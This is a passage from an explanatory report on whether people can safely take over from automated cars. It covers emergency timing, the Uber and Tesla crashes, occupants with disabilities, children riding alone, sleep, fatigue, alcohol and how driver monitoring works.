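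The simpler model responded in 34 events, braking a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human driver, and crashed in three of them. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, but the model's delay is the same however fast the car moves. For example, a hypothetical car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.85 metres from the marking. If it drifts across at 1 metre per second, it is about 0.7 metres into the next lane when the model starts to brake. At 2 metres per second, it is 1.8 metres in, so the whole car has crossed the line.

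The other model, which uses fuzzy logic to brake in proportion to the threat, had no crashes. It braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the human drivers, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that this model is too careful and the first is not competent enough.

The comparison makes the human drivers look somewhat better than they are, because near-crashes are by definition events that ended well and an earlier selection had dropped cases in which distraction contributed. But only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so leaving crashes out cannot have changed much. The drivers were also younger than average and probably no more careful than most. A benchmark model that crashes where they did not is too lenient, since it could label a crash unpreventable when ordinary attentive drivers would have avoided it. The specific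 cut-in formula does not depend on either model, so this problem does not extend to it.

### A burst tyre

SAE International does rely on the person in one sudden emergency, a tyre bursting on a Level 3 car. The user is meant to feel the car handling badly, take over without waiting for an alert, and pull onto the shoulder. Whether a person has time to do this depends on the car's speed, but SAE sets one version of the example in stop-and-go traffic and gives no speed for the other.

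Suppose that the burst tyre pulls the car onto a gentle curve with a radius of 1,300 metres and that nothing steers against the pull. The radius is invented, and a real blow-out would not produce the same curve at every speed. The car drifts sideways by

½ × (speed² / radius) × time²

A drifting car with 0.85 metres of room on each side crosses the lane marking after 5.6 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour, but after 1.3 seconds at 130. A user who took three seconds to take over would correct the drift with time to spare in a traffic jam. On a fast motorway, the car would by then have drifted 4.5 metres, more than the width of a lane.

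Takeover experiments usually time the response to an alert, so their averages may not carry over exactly to a burst tyre. A violent pull is hard to miss, and people could respond to it faster than to a beep. But choosing which way to steer is harder than the simple braking tasks that produced average takeover times below one second. SAE's example is believable at low speed, but at motorway speed it works only if the system holds the car in its lane until the user is ready. The user then feels less of the pull that was supposed to warn them.

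UN Regulation 157 relies less on the user. It classes a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe vehicle failure, along with a loss of power or failed brakes, and allows the system to start bringing the car to a stop immediately. After an ordinary takeover request, the system must wait at least 10 seconds before doing so. The regulation counts a fault as severe only if it would also affect manual driving, so a person who takes over gets a car that is hard to control.

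SAE J3016 gives examples in which a faulty brake caliper makes a car pull to the left when braking in slow traffic. At Level 2, the driver sees the car deviating and corrects it. At Level 3, J3016 also assumes that the person will notice. At Level 4, the system detects the deviation, steers against it and continues in a restricted mode until it can stop safely.

A complete loss of power or computing is worse than a burst tyre, because nothing is steering the car. At 130 kilometres per hour, it would travel 108 metres out of control in three seconds. Duplicate brakes, steering and power supplies can keep the car under control during that time, which an alert cannot do.

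### Failures without a warning

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that a system still under development was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator sat in the driver's seat.

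The car's sensors had picked Herzberg up in good time. The trade news site Smart Cities Dive reported the NTSB's finding that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, which left it unable to predict her path. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail on the last moments:

| Time before impact | What happened |
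|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg |
| 1.5 s | It plans to swerve around her, treating her as a stationary object |
| 1.2 s | It identifies an imminent collision; the car is doing 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| 0.2 s | It alerts the operator that it is slowing down |

Because the system's emergency braking and steering behaved erratically, Uber's developers had disabled them, leaving only a gradual slowdown. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports the NTSB's conclusion that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The operator therefore had to respond to the emergency but, according to Fortune (2019), was watching a video on a mobile device.

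Stopping from 40 miles per hour at 6 metres per second squared takes 26.6 metres, which the car covers in 1.5 seconds at full speed. Allowing half a second to react, the system would have had to recognise the danger 2 seconds before impact, and it had been detecting Herzberg for much longer than that. The alert came when she was less than 4 metres away. An operator watching the road might have prevented the crash, but one who waited for the alert could not have. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact.

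The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot switched off less than one second before the first impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels 31 metres in a second and needs 78 metres of braking to stop, so a handover that late leaves the driver too little distance to stop.

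However, the switch-off probably did not cause these crashes. Where NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds. In the eleven crashes with suitable data, every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

Uber's Tempe car was a prototype with a safety operator, and Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so in both cases somebody had a duty to watch the road while the danger was visible. A Level 3 user has no such duty. If a Level 3 system failed in the same way, the final alert would be the user's only warning.

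### Showing drivers what the car has missed

If the system cannot detect its own mistake, a display of what it does detect might help the driver notice what it has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Each drove around a town by day or by night and encountered six silent failures. The hazard was in plain view in three of them and hidden at first in the other three, as when a pedestrian was behind a parked vehicle.

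A quarter of the drivers had no special display. For the others, a head-up display put coloured boxes around the objects the system had detected, drew the system's planned path as a green line, or did both. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran straight through it, and no alarm sounded.

In 32 of the 218 events analysed, about one in seven, the driver never took over. Takeovers came an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. The researchers counted any sufficient movement of the wheel or brake pedal as a success and then paused the simulator, so they did not test whether the driver would have avoided the hazard. At an assumed 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 15 metres in 1.1 seconds but needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

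The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but Wang and colleagues found an indirect one: drivers with a display reported better situation awareness, and drivers who reported better awareness took over more often. However, the drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, and someone who has just avoided a crash may well remember having been alert. The researchers list knowledge of the outcome as one possible source of distortion.

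Conditions on the road mattered more. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds less when the hazard was hidden at first than when it was visible. The green line also had the unwelcome effect of making drivers trust the system more than those with no display did, even though they rated it after it had failed.

These drivers had practised a silent failure beforehand and were supposed to be watching for trouble. The paper cites earlier experiments in which drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures. A missing box on the windscreen would not help a Level 3 user who is reading a book.

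### When people do rescue the car

People do sometimes step in and prevent a crash, and in the silent-failure experiment they at least touched the controls in six events out of seven. It would be wrong to conclude that a person is worthless as a backup. The question is how much time the problem allows. Dividing the stopping-distance formula by the speed gives the warning needed before a stationary obstacle:

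time needed = reaction time + speed / (2 × deceleration)

At 130 kilometres per hour, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, someone who takes three seconds to respond needs 6 seconds of warning. An attentive driver with the UN model's 1.15-second delay needs 4.2 seconds. Swerving can take less time than braking, but it requires a free lane, and a person who has just looked up does not know whether there is one.

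NHTSA's later review of Autopilot crashes shows how much time real hazards allow. In 109 cases, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these figures:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
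| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% |

An attentive driver would have had a good chance of avoiding more than half of these crashes, and could probably have made many of the others less severe. But among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These crashes show that having time to react is of little use if the driver isn't looking. Because the sample contains only crashes, it leaves out drivers who braked in time and can't show how often people prevent a crash when using Autopilot.

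Intervening can also go wrong. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while its speed control stayed on. Forty-three of them happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

A Level 3 user can help most with problems that build up slowly and the system can detect early. Regulation 157 lists road works, bad weather, missing lane markings and approaching emergency vehicles among the unplanned events that call for a takeover request. These usually leave time for a person to look up and decide what to do, especially if the car slows in the meantime. The same list includes a load falling from a lorry, which may leave no time. In that case the car has to brake first, and the person can take over afterwards to steer around the debris.

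## What if the occupant has never driven or has a disability that prevents driving?

A child, an adult who never took lessons or a blind person may hear and understand a takeover request but be unable to act on it, even with a minute's warning. Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026), in *Navigating Toward AI*, surveyed 1,735 American adults for the American Foundation for the Blind, and 502 of them (29%) did not drive. Of these, 321 had never or rarely driven and 181 had stopped driving. Well over half of the sample had a disability or chronic health condition, so the 29% does not represent American adults as a whole. Among respondents with neither, 9% did not drive.

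### What professionals and buyers have to learn

Under J3016, the fallback-ready user should be properly qualified, but the document does not specify the qualification. The industry has filled in much of the detail for professionals. In July 2026, SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) introduced a procedure for certifying people who sit in automated test cars and take over when necessary. Candidates build on a basic certificate for professional drivers, set out in SAE International's *Driving Level Skill Certification* (2025), and take a further skill examination with a certified examiner. The scheme is a recommended practice. Drivers can use it to prove their skill, and test facilities can use it when hiring.

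An older industry guide, AVSC's *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), covers selection, basic training, training on the automated system, the first drives on public roads and periodic re-evaluation.

Buyers get much less training. In April 2026 California approved new rules for putting automated vehicles on the market. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer that sells these vehicles must have an education plan for buyers. The plan must explain how to switch the system on and off, what happens if a sensor is damaged, and how people who buy the car second-hand will learn all this. Its listed contents don't include a driving test or a practice takeover. Before first using the system, the buyer must accept an agreement certifying that they understand its capabilities and restrictions. Good Morning America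 reported that Mercedes-Benz required users of Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, to watch a video before they could engage it.

Part of this gap is reasonable. A test driver sits in a prototype that engineers expect to fail, while a buyer gets a finished product and normally already has a driving licence. But accepting an agreement does not show that the buyer can take over, and a test driver probably gets more practice at taking over than an owner does.

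### Does training help, and does skill last?

Training seems to help people who can already drive. *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (University of Nottingham and RAC Foundation, 2020) describes an experiment with two groups of experienced drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. One group read an operating manual, and the other received behavioural training built around a checklist called CHAT, short for "check, assess and takeover". The CHAT group behaved in a more measured way and better understood the car's capabilities and limits. California guarantees buyers something closer to the manual, the less effective method.

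*Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery* describes a larger simulator study in which 113 people received either simple or elaborate training. Drivers and automation worked together better when the drivers had practised with the system and learned the logic behind it. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant also found benefits from an online course, but they focused on how people switch the automation on, which is easier than taking over from it.

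None of this replaces learning to drive. If someone without a licence sat in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car, their first takeover could also be their first time steering a car, possibly at 130 kilometres per hour.

It is less clear whether people who used to drive could take over safely. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* reviews evidence that unused skills fade, and that mental skills fade more than physical ones. It cites tests of pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then spent most of their careers flying with a high degree of automation. Their handling of the controls was rusty but largely intact, but they did much worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next steps and recognising failed instruments. If drivers lose skill in the same way, someone returning after ten years would still know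 how to brake but would struggle to make sense of the traffic. Level 3 owners should lose less skill, because they still drive by hand wherever the system does not work.

Some Tesla owners already feel less at ease driving without automation. One interviewee in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* said, "As soon as I have to take over, I feel very uncomfortable". Discomfort doesn't necessarily mean bad driving, though. Another interviewee, who had borrowed a friend's ordinary car, was too frightened to look away from the road and so was at least paying attention.

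### Children riding alone

Driverless taxis already carry passengers who are too young to drive. Waymo opened its Nashville service to 13- to 17-year-olds in September 2026, according to Williams in *Local Waymo service now available to teens ages 13-17*. Phoenix was the only other place where the company offered rides to minors.

A child riding alone in a driverless car has neither a driver nor an accompanying adult. A taxi driver can notice that a child is ill, or refuse to let one out beside fast traffic. Engineers have started to consider this problem. *A Companion App for an Autonomous Family Vehicle* (2026) cites a 2021 proposal for a vehicle that would make up for the absence of a required companion.

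Remote staff can do part of that job. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car carrying two 15-year-olds, who were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it, and alerted the police. The company could stop the car, but it had nobody there to deal with the passengers. Closer monitoring might help it notice a child in trouble, but would somewhat reduce every passenger's privacy.

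### Which disabilities rule out a takeover?

Many disabled people drive. In the survey by Heydarian and colleagues, 57% of people with physical disabilities drove, compared with 17% of those who were blind or had low vision. Whether a disabled person can take over depends on which part of the takeover the disability affects.

| What the disability affects | Part of the takeover at risk | Could the person still take over? |
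|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Noticing the alert | Yes, if the alert also uses light or vibration |
| Use of the arms or legs | Steering and braking | Yes, if the person drives with adapted controls and the handover suits them |
| Speed of understanding | Working out the traffic and choosing an action | Sometimes, with a longer time budget |
| Sight | Looking up and finding the hazard | Only with enough sight to drive |

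Adapted controls change the takeover in ways that a standard design could miss. For example, a driver who cannot use their legs might brake with a hand lever. They need one hand for the lever and the other for the wheel, so they must put down a phone before taking over, while a driver using pedals can brake with the phone still in hand. If the driver has no feeling in their legs, they may not notice an alert from a vibrating seat. The system must also recognise a pull on the lever as a deliberate control input. An average takeover time measured with ordinary pedals may not predict how long this driver needs, even though they may be fully capable of taking over.

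Slower understanding is harder to assess. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, had the largest effect on the likelihood of a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Surprisingly, people who were better at holding back an impulse had a higher risk of collision. These results do not give a minimum score for acting as the fallback. Age would be a poor substitute because it has had no consistent effect on takeover time.

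Low vision can also leave a person with some sight, but not enough to take over driving. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (Colley, Aescht et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 80% of legally blind Americans have useful residual vision. But one participant in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez et al., 2025) had a central field of only 7 or 8 degrees. At a distance of 50 metres, a field of 8 degrees covers a strip about 7 metres wide, or two motorway lanes. At 10 metres the strip is 1.4 metres wide, narrower than a car. Someone with this field would have to build up the scene piece by piece in a few seconds.

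### The people with the most to gain

Blind people are among those keenest on automated cars, but they can't use a Level 3 car on their own. In the American survey, 47% of blind and low-vision respondents thought developing automated vehicles was "extremely important", compared with 12% of sighted people. Among non-drivers the figure was 37%, compared with 11% among drivers. Colley and colleagues cite a worldwide total of 253 million people with vision impairment, of whom 36 million are blind and 217 million have moderate to severe impairment. Ma and colleagues give a total of about 289 million.

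The California DMV defines a fallback-ready user as a person in the driver's seat "who is able to operate the vehicle", which excludes a blind owner travelling alone. The owner could bring a friend who drives, but 14 of the 16 blind people in the study by Ma and colleagues already relied at least partly on relatives or support workers to drive them. Many disliked the burden this placed on others. Participants saw owning a driverless car as the best route to independence, and one asked why blind people could not own such a car if driverless taxis could operate.

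Driverless taxis avoid the problem because their passengers need no driving licence, as Waymo's teenage riders show. But these services depend on the law letting the company remove its own driver. California allows this under a deployment permit, which requires the manufacturer to certify, among other things, that it continuously monitors the vehicle and its communication link. In Washington, D.C., the American Council of the Blind has called on officials to let Waymo legally operate without a human driver in the vehicle and accept all riders. In Britain, Robin Spinks of the Royal National Institute of Blind People described a Waymo ride as the realisation of a dream, though in an article that Waymo published ahead of its planned London launch.

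The American Foundation for the Blind is more guarded. It wants explicit accessibility regulations and continued investment in public transport. In its survey, 98% of respondents rated good public transport at least somewhat important, but only 47% said the same about developing automated vehicles. Blind and low-vision people were the only disability group whose enthusiasm for automated vehicles differed markedly from that of non-disabled people.

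Heydarian and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which older adults were more willing to try driverless cars with features including an "ability to override the automated system". A Level 4 car can offer an override without depending on it for safety.

### Explaining what has gone wrong

When a driverless car brakes hard and stops, a blind passenger may not know why, because they can't look out and see the crash ahead. Ma and colleagues took their 16 participants, in six groups, on rides in a car whose human driver stayed silent to imitate a driverless one. The participants wanted to be able to ask why the car had braked, and they generally preferred to get information through speech rather than touch. They also disliked constant commentary, especially about things they couldn't act on. One participant worried about being locked in after a crash.

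Colley and colleagues tested how much a driverless car should say to its passengers. They showed 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, three online videos of the same journey. The first gave only safety-relevant information. The second added the car's manoeuvres and route changes, such as a message that an accident had closed the road ahead and the car was waiting to pass. The third added sights and a description of the destination. Trust and user experience improved with more information, but the benefit appeared to level off at the second version, which visually impaired participants often preferred. Watching a video at home is very different from sitting in a stopped car on a busy road, so the experiment is better evidence about routine messages than about emergencies.

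Speech also fails some people. A deaf passenger cannot use it, and a blind passenger may miss it when children are talking. In *Light My Way* (2025), five blind and visually impaired people tried early devices for exploring a car's surroundings, and they generally liked touch combined with speech. Ma and colleagues reported doubts about touch, but their participants handled everyday objects, such as modelling clay and a rubber band, and had to imagine what the sensations might mean in a car. Touch may be more useful when it conveys something specific.

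Automated cars already in service do not always give basic spoken instructions. Evinced, a company that sells accessibility software, described a Zoox robotaxi ride taken by a blind tester, Lucy Greco. The car gave no spoken instructions on where to sit or how to start the ride, and she had no obvious way to find the illuminated start button. Among the 35 blind and low-vision people in the American survey who had ridden in an automated vehicle, 49% called the experience fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. These figures may overstate how accessible driverless cars are, because about 41% of all riders had been in a self-driving Tesla, and many of those rides may have had a person at the wheel who could help.

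California requires driverless passenger vehicles to have a two-way link so that staff can support passengers if a failure endangers them. Emergency officials near the vehicle must be able to reach staff within 30 seconds, but the clause on passengers sets no time limit. A link that depends on finding a button on a screen would not help Greco, and one that works only by voice would not help someone who cannot speak. Heydarian and colleagues therefore recommend redundant emergency systems that work regardless of a passenger's vision, hearing, speech, mobility or cognitive disability.

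Passengers also need a way to request a stop. They decide only that the trip should end, and the system still chooses where to stop and how to get there, so making the request does not turn them into fallback-ready users.

### Getting out safely

A blind passenger in an ordinary taxi often relies on the driver to say whether it is safe to open the door. Participants in *Light My Way* wanted the same help from a driverless car. They wanted to know about poles, parked vehicles and slippery ground, which side to get out on, and how far away their destination was and in which direction. Most of all, they wanted the car to warn them aloud about approaching cyclists without being asked.

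The researchers built a device called PathFinder to meet these needs. When the car stops, a voice announces the distance and direction of the destination. A raised needle also points towards it. Five buttons represent areas around the car. A button rises when its area contains an obstacle, and pressing it gives a spoken description. A phone app could provide much of the same information, but one participant objected that she did not have enough hands for a phone while getting out.

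This help is most valuable when the car stops somewhere unexpected. One blind rider told Heydarian and colleagues of being dropped off nowhere near the right place "more times than I can count". If a fault can end the trip on any street, the car has to be able to describe a place the passenger didn't choose.

Wheelchair users often cannot get into a driverless car. Only 9 of the 159 people with physical disabilities in the survey (about 6%) had ridden in an automated vehicle, compared with 11% of respondents without disabilities. Heydarian and colleagues suggest that many could not enter the vehicles, which generally lack ramps and a way for passengers to secure their own wheelchairs. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) cites a finding that no existing restraint system is at once crashworthy, usable without help and suitable for a wide range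 of wheelchairs. It also cites a simulation in which adding wheelchair access to an existing shuttle design cut its driving range by 38%, while a shuttle designed for access from the start avoided that loss.

A ramp also limits where the car can stop. A power-wheelchair user in the survey said that a ramp lowered to the street instead of the kerb would be very steep and unsafe. Suppose a ramp is 1.5 metres long and the cabin floor is 35 centimetres above the road. The ramp would slope at about 13.5 degrees if lowered to the road, but only 7.7 degrees if lowered to a kerb 15 centimetres high.

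*When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a car that parks correctly beside a wheelchair-accessible kerb ramp but does not recognise that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. The passenger can see the problem and needs a way to tell the car to move. After a serious fault, however, the car may be unable to move. If it has stopped on a motorway shoulder next to a crash barrier, a passenger who can walk may be able to climb over the barrier and wait away from the traffic, but a wheelchair user may have to stay in the car until help arrives.

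## What if the driver is asleep, drunk or ill, and can the car tell?

Even an experienced, licensed driver may sometimes be unable to take over. The cause determines whether an earlier warning would help. A sleeping driver may be fit to drive a few minutes after an alarm, but a drunk driver needs hours to sober up.

### Sleep and the minutes after waking

In a survey of 280 people for *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving* (2026), about 42% said they would sleep in an automated car if it allowed them to. Some drivers already fall asleep while using Level 2 systems on motorways, according to news reports cited in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021).

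Drivers who have just woken can be groggy and slow to think for up to 30 minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. To measure how it affects takeovers, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, had 24 people nap in a driving simulator. The participants came in the evening, after being told to sleep no more than four hours the night before. On three drives the seat reclined and they could sleep for 20, 40 or 60 minutes, while electrodes on the scalp recorded how deeply they slept. Then the seat came upright, an alarm sounded and a voice said that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds.

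The average takeover time was 16.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds. This includes drives on which the person had already woken up or had never fallen asleep. About 85% of takeovers would have exceeded the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 guarantees, whether the times followed a normal or a log-normal distribution. Some people could probably have been faster, since the road was straight and empty and they had to wait for the seat.

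A second paper on the same experiment, *Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), covers how well participants drove after waking. Takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage of sleep, but participants made more driving errors after the deeper stages. Nap length did not predict errors. Airlines limit cockpit naps to 40 minutes to keep pilots out of deep sleep, and the results suggest that a similar limit would not protect drivers.

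Other experiments show how long the impairment lasts. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) woke 31 drivers from stable sleep and found that they made more errors when they took over 15 seconds later. Their lane keeping was very poor for the first three minutes, and their speed was less steady for at least ten. *Resync* (2021) cites earlier work by Wörle in which 60 seconds seemed to be enough for a takeover after sleep, although reactions were about 3 seconds slower. The findings are compatible because a person can take over within a minute and still drive badly for several more.

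People take even longer when they can choose when to take over. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025), nine people did 33 simulator drives in total, with no time pressure. They switched off the automation an average of 1.5 minutes after the alarm, and the slowest took about 3.5 minutes. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 3.3 kilometres in 1.5 minutes, so only a handover planned well ahead could allow for that delay.

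According to an incident report that Tomzig and colleagues cite, a first officer on a 2011 Air Canada flight returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after waking.

### Fatigue from having nothing to do

Drowsiness is common even when people drive by hand. Macek (2026), in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, collects the American figures:

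| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Driving time during which the driver is drowsy | 1.57% |
| Crashes of all severities that involve a drowsy driver | About 9% |
| Fatal crashes in 2023, from police reports | 1.5% |
| Fatal crashes in 2017–2021, from a statistical model | 17.6% |
| Adults who drove while struggling to keep their eyes open in the past 30 days (2023) | 19.5% |

The first two figures come from video of volunteers' eyes in the same large study. They imply that the odds of drowsiness are about six times higher in crashes than in ordinary driving. Police miss most cases in their reports because the impact wakes the driver up. Walford (2026) reports in *61% of Drivers Has Driven While Drowsy, NSF Finds* that about 40% of American drivers do not recognise basic warning signs of drowsiness, such as frequent blinking and head-nodding.

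Automation can bring on fatigue in people who started the trip alert. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, people in a simulated automated car showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and only after about 40 minutes.

Fatigue only slightly slowed the drivers who stayed awake. The slowest 30% or so of the sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for people after a long drive. *Tiredness and level 3 –automated driving*, from the German insurers' accident research group UDV, likewise found that 12 to 15 seconds of warning was enough for most drivers after a long drive. The main danger of fatigue is therefore that drivers fall asleep. UDV considers a Level 3 drive of more than 15 minutes unsafe if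 the driver has nothing else to do.

### Does better automation produce a worse backup?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave that operator the tasks they could not automate, including rescuing the system when it fails. Meanwhile, the operator must watch a process that rarely needs attention, which people do badly, and loses the skills that a rescue requires. As a car's automation improves, it issues fewer takeover requests. The driver then has less to do, becomes sleepier and gets less practice, and so is less able to respond to the requests that remain.

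Flynn-Evans and colleagues studied sleepiness in 59 people in a simulator at NASA. Each person drove for about 48 minutes and, separately, supervised a self-driving car for the same length of time with their hands on the wheel. They ran the experiment twice without music and once with music the participants chose. The researchers measured slow rolling eye movements, which mark the transition to sleep, and lapses, which are responses slower than half a second in a five-minute reaction test after the drive.

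| Average per person | Driving | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements, first group | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Slow rolling eye movements, second group | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Slow rolling eye movements, with music | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Lapses, first group | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Lapses, second group | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Lapses, with music | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Supervising made people sleepier in all three groups, but with music it did not measurably worsen their attention. The participants were ordinary people on their usual schedules, but they slept only about six hours a night.

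Results from a real motorway are milder. Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, studied 89 drivers in Sweden, by day after a full night's sleep and at night when short of sleep. Level 2 automation made them slightly sleepier overall, but had little or no effect by day. Most of their sleepiness came from the time of day and lack of sleep. Automation therefore seems to bring out existing tiredness more than it causes it.

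Neither experiment tested Bainbridge's full argument, because neither compared a reliable system with a less reliable one. Drivers may also turn automation on because they already feel sleepy. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) outlines a study of this possibility, using recordings of more than 230 drivers over periods of up to 18 months.

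Even if the argument is right, better automation can reduce the total danger. Suppose a car issues 100 takeover requests over its life and its users miss 1% of them, or one request. If an improved car issues only 10 and its users miss 2%, the expected number of missed requests falls to 0.2. That number would rise above one only if the share of requests missed grew more than tenfold.

A Level 3 user can also stay awake by doing something, such as using a phone or playing a game, but the distraction slows the takeover, so the designer has to choose between boredom and distraction.

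### Alcohol and drugs

Intoxicated drivers were involved in 28% of fatal crashes in Sweden in 2020, according to figures cited in *The influence of alcohol and automation on drivers' visual behavior* (Tivesten, Broo and Ljung Aust, 2023). Alcohol alone was involved in 19% of fatal crashes, and drugs, with or without alcohol, in 9%.

Few experiments have tested how alcohol affects takeovers. In one, 36 drivers in a simulator had a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05% or 0.08%. At 0.08%, they needed longer to take over and controlled speed and steering less well. The effects at 0.05% were smaller and less certain. Researchers have studied the effects of other drugs on takeovers even less.

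Drunk drivers can't be relied on to judge their own condition. In another simulator experiment, people with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.07% drove much worse without realising it. A Level 3 car may encourage this misjudgement, because someone who would not drive home after four beers may feel able to sit behind the wheel while the car drives.

### Sudden illness

A seizure, a faint or a heart attack can incapacitate a driver without warning. American crash records do not clearly show how often this happens. According to Macek, 1.8% of drivers in fatal crashes in 2023 were drowsy, asleep, fatigued, ill or blacked out, but this figure does not separate medical emergencies from tiredness. Police also have trouble telling whether a driver who died in a crash had collapsed or fallen asleep beforehand.

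Researchers cannot ethically cause a seizure to test a takeover, but an unconscious driver will not respond, however much time the car allows. A driver with very low blood sugar may be harder to deal with, because they can be confused while their eyes are open and their hands still move. They might accept the takeover request and then be unable to drive.

### How a car judges whether someone is available

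Driver monitoring combines several kinds of evidence:

1. Sensors in the seat and the belt buckle show whether someone is sitting there and wearing a belt.
2. A camera, usually with infrared light so that it works in the dark, finds the face and measures the position and angle of the head.
3. Software locates the pupils and eyelids, and estimates where the person is looking and for how long the eyes are shut.
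4. Movements of the steering wheel, pedals and buttons show deliberate action.
5. The software combines these signals over some seconds or minutes and classifies the person as available or not.

A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. For example, a driver whose eyes are shut for 9 seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%. A single long closure suggests the driver has dozed off, whereas a rising PERCLOS can give some warning before that happens.

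UN Regulation 157 requires the system to issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. The system must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. If a driver fell asleep just after giving the last sign, up to 45 seconds could pass before that request.

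This rule can catch a sleeping or unconscious person, but a drunk person can pass because they still blink and move their head. China's rules address the problem more directly by requiring the car to monitor the user's ability to take over.

### How often monitoring is wrong

Detecting drunkenness from behaviour is still unreliable. Göbel, Peuckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of Driving Behavior and Monitoring System*, recorded 23 people in a simulator, sober and drunk, and trained software to tell the two states apart using their gaze and driving. The software was right in just over 70% of cases in the city and up to 80% on rural roads. The researchers consider this far too low for a production car.

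The problem is worse because few drivers are drunk. If 1 driver in 100 is drunk and a system judges 80% of both drunk and sober drivers correctly, then among 10,000 drivers it would flag 80 of the 100 drunk drivers and 1,980 of the 9,900 sober ones. Only about 4% of its alarms would be right, and few people would buy a car that stopped for every alarm.

Automation also removes much of the evidence that a driver is impaired. In driving studies, the most sensitive sign of drunkenness is how much the car weaves in its lane, but an automated car steers itself. Tivesten and colleagues therefore looked at drivers' gaze. Twenty-six Volvo employees drove on a test track at up to 50 kilometres per hour, first sober and then with a blood alcohol concentration of about 0.1%, while doing tasks such as dialling a phone number. One group drove by hand, another used Level 2 assistance, and a third used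 a simulated automated car and could look away from the road freely.

Drunk drivers looked away from the road for longer in all three groups. But sober people in the automated car also looked away far more than sober people who were driving, so a long glance at a screen in an automated car is weak evidence of drinking. The software has to account for the car's mode and what the person is doing. The researchers also had to drop two participants because they wore sunglasses.

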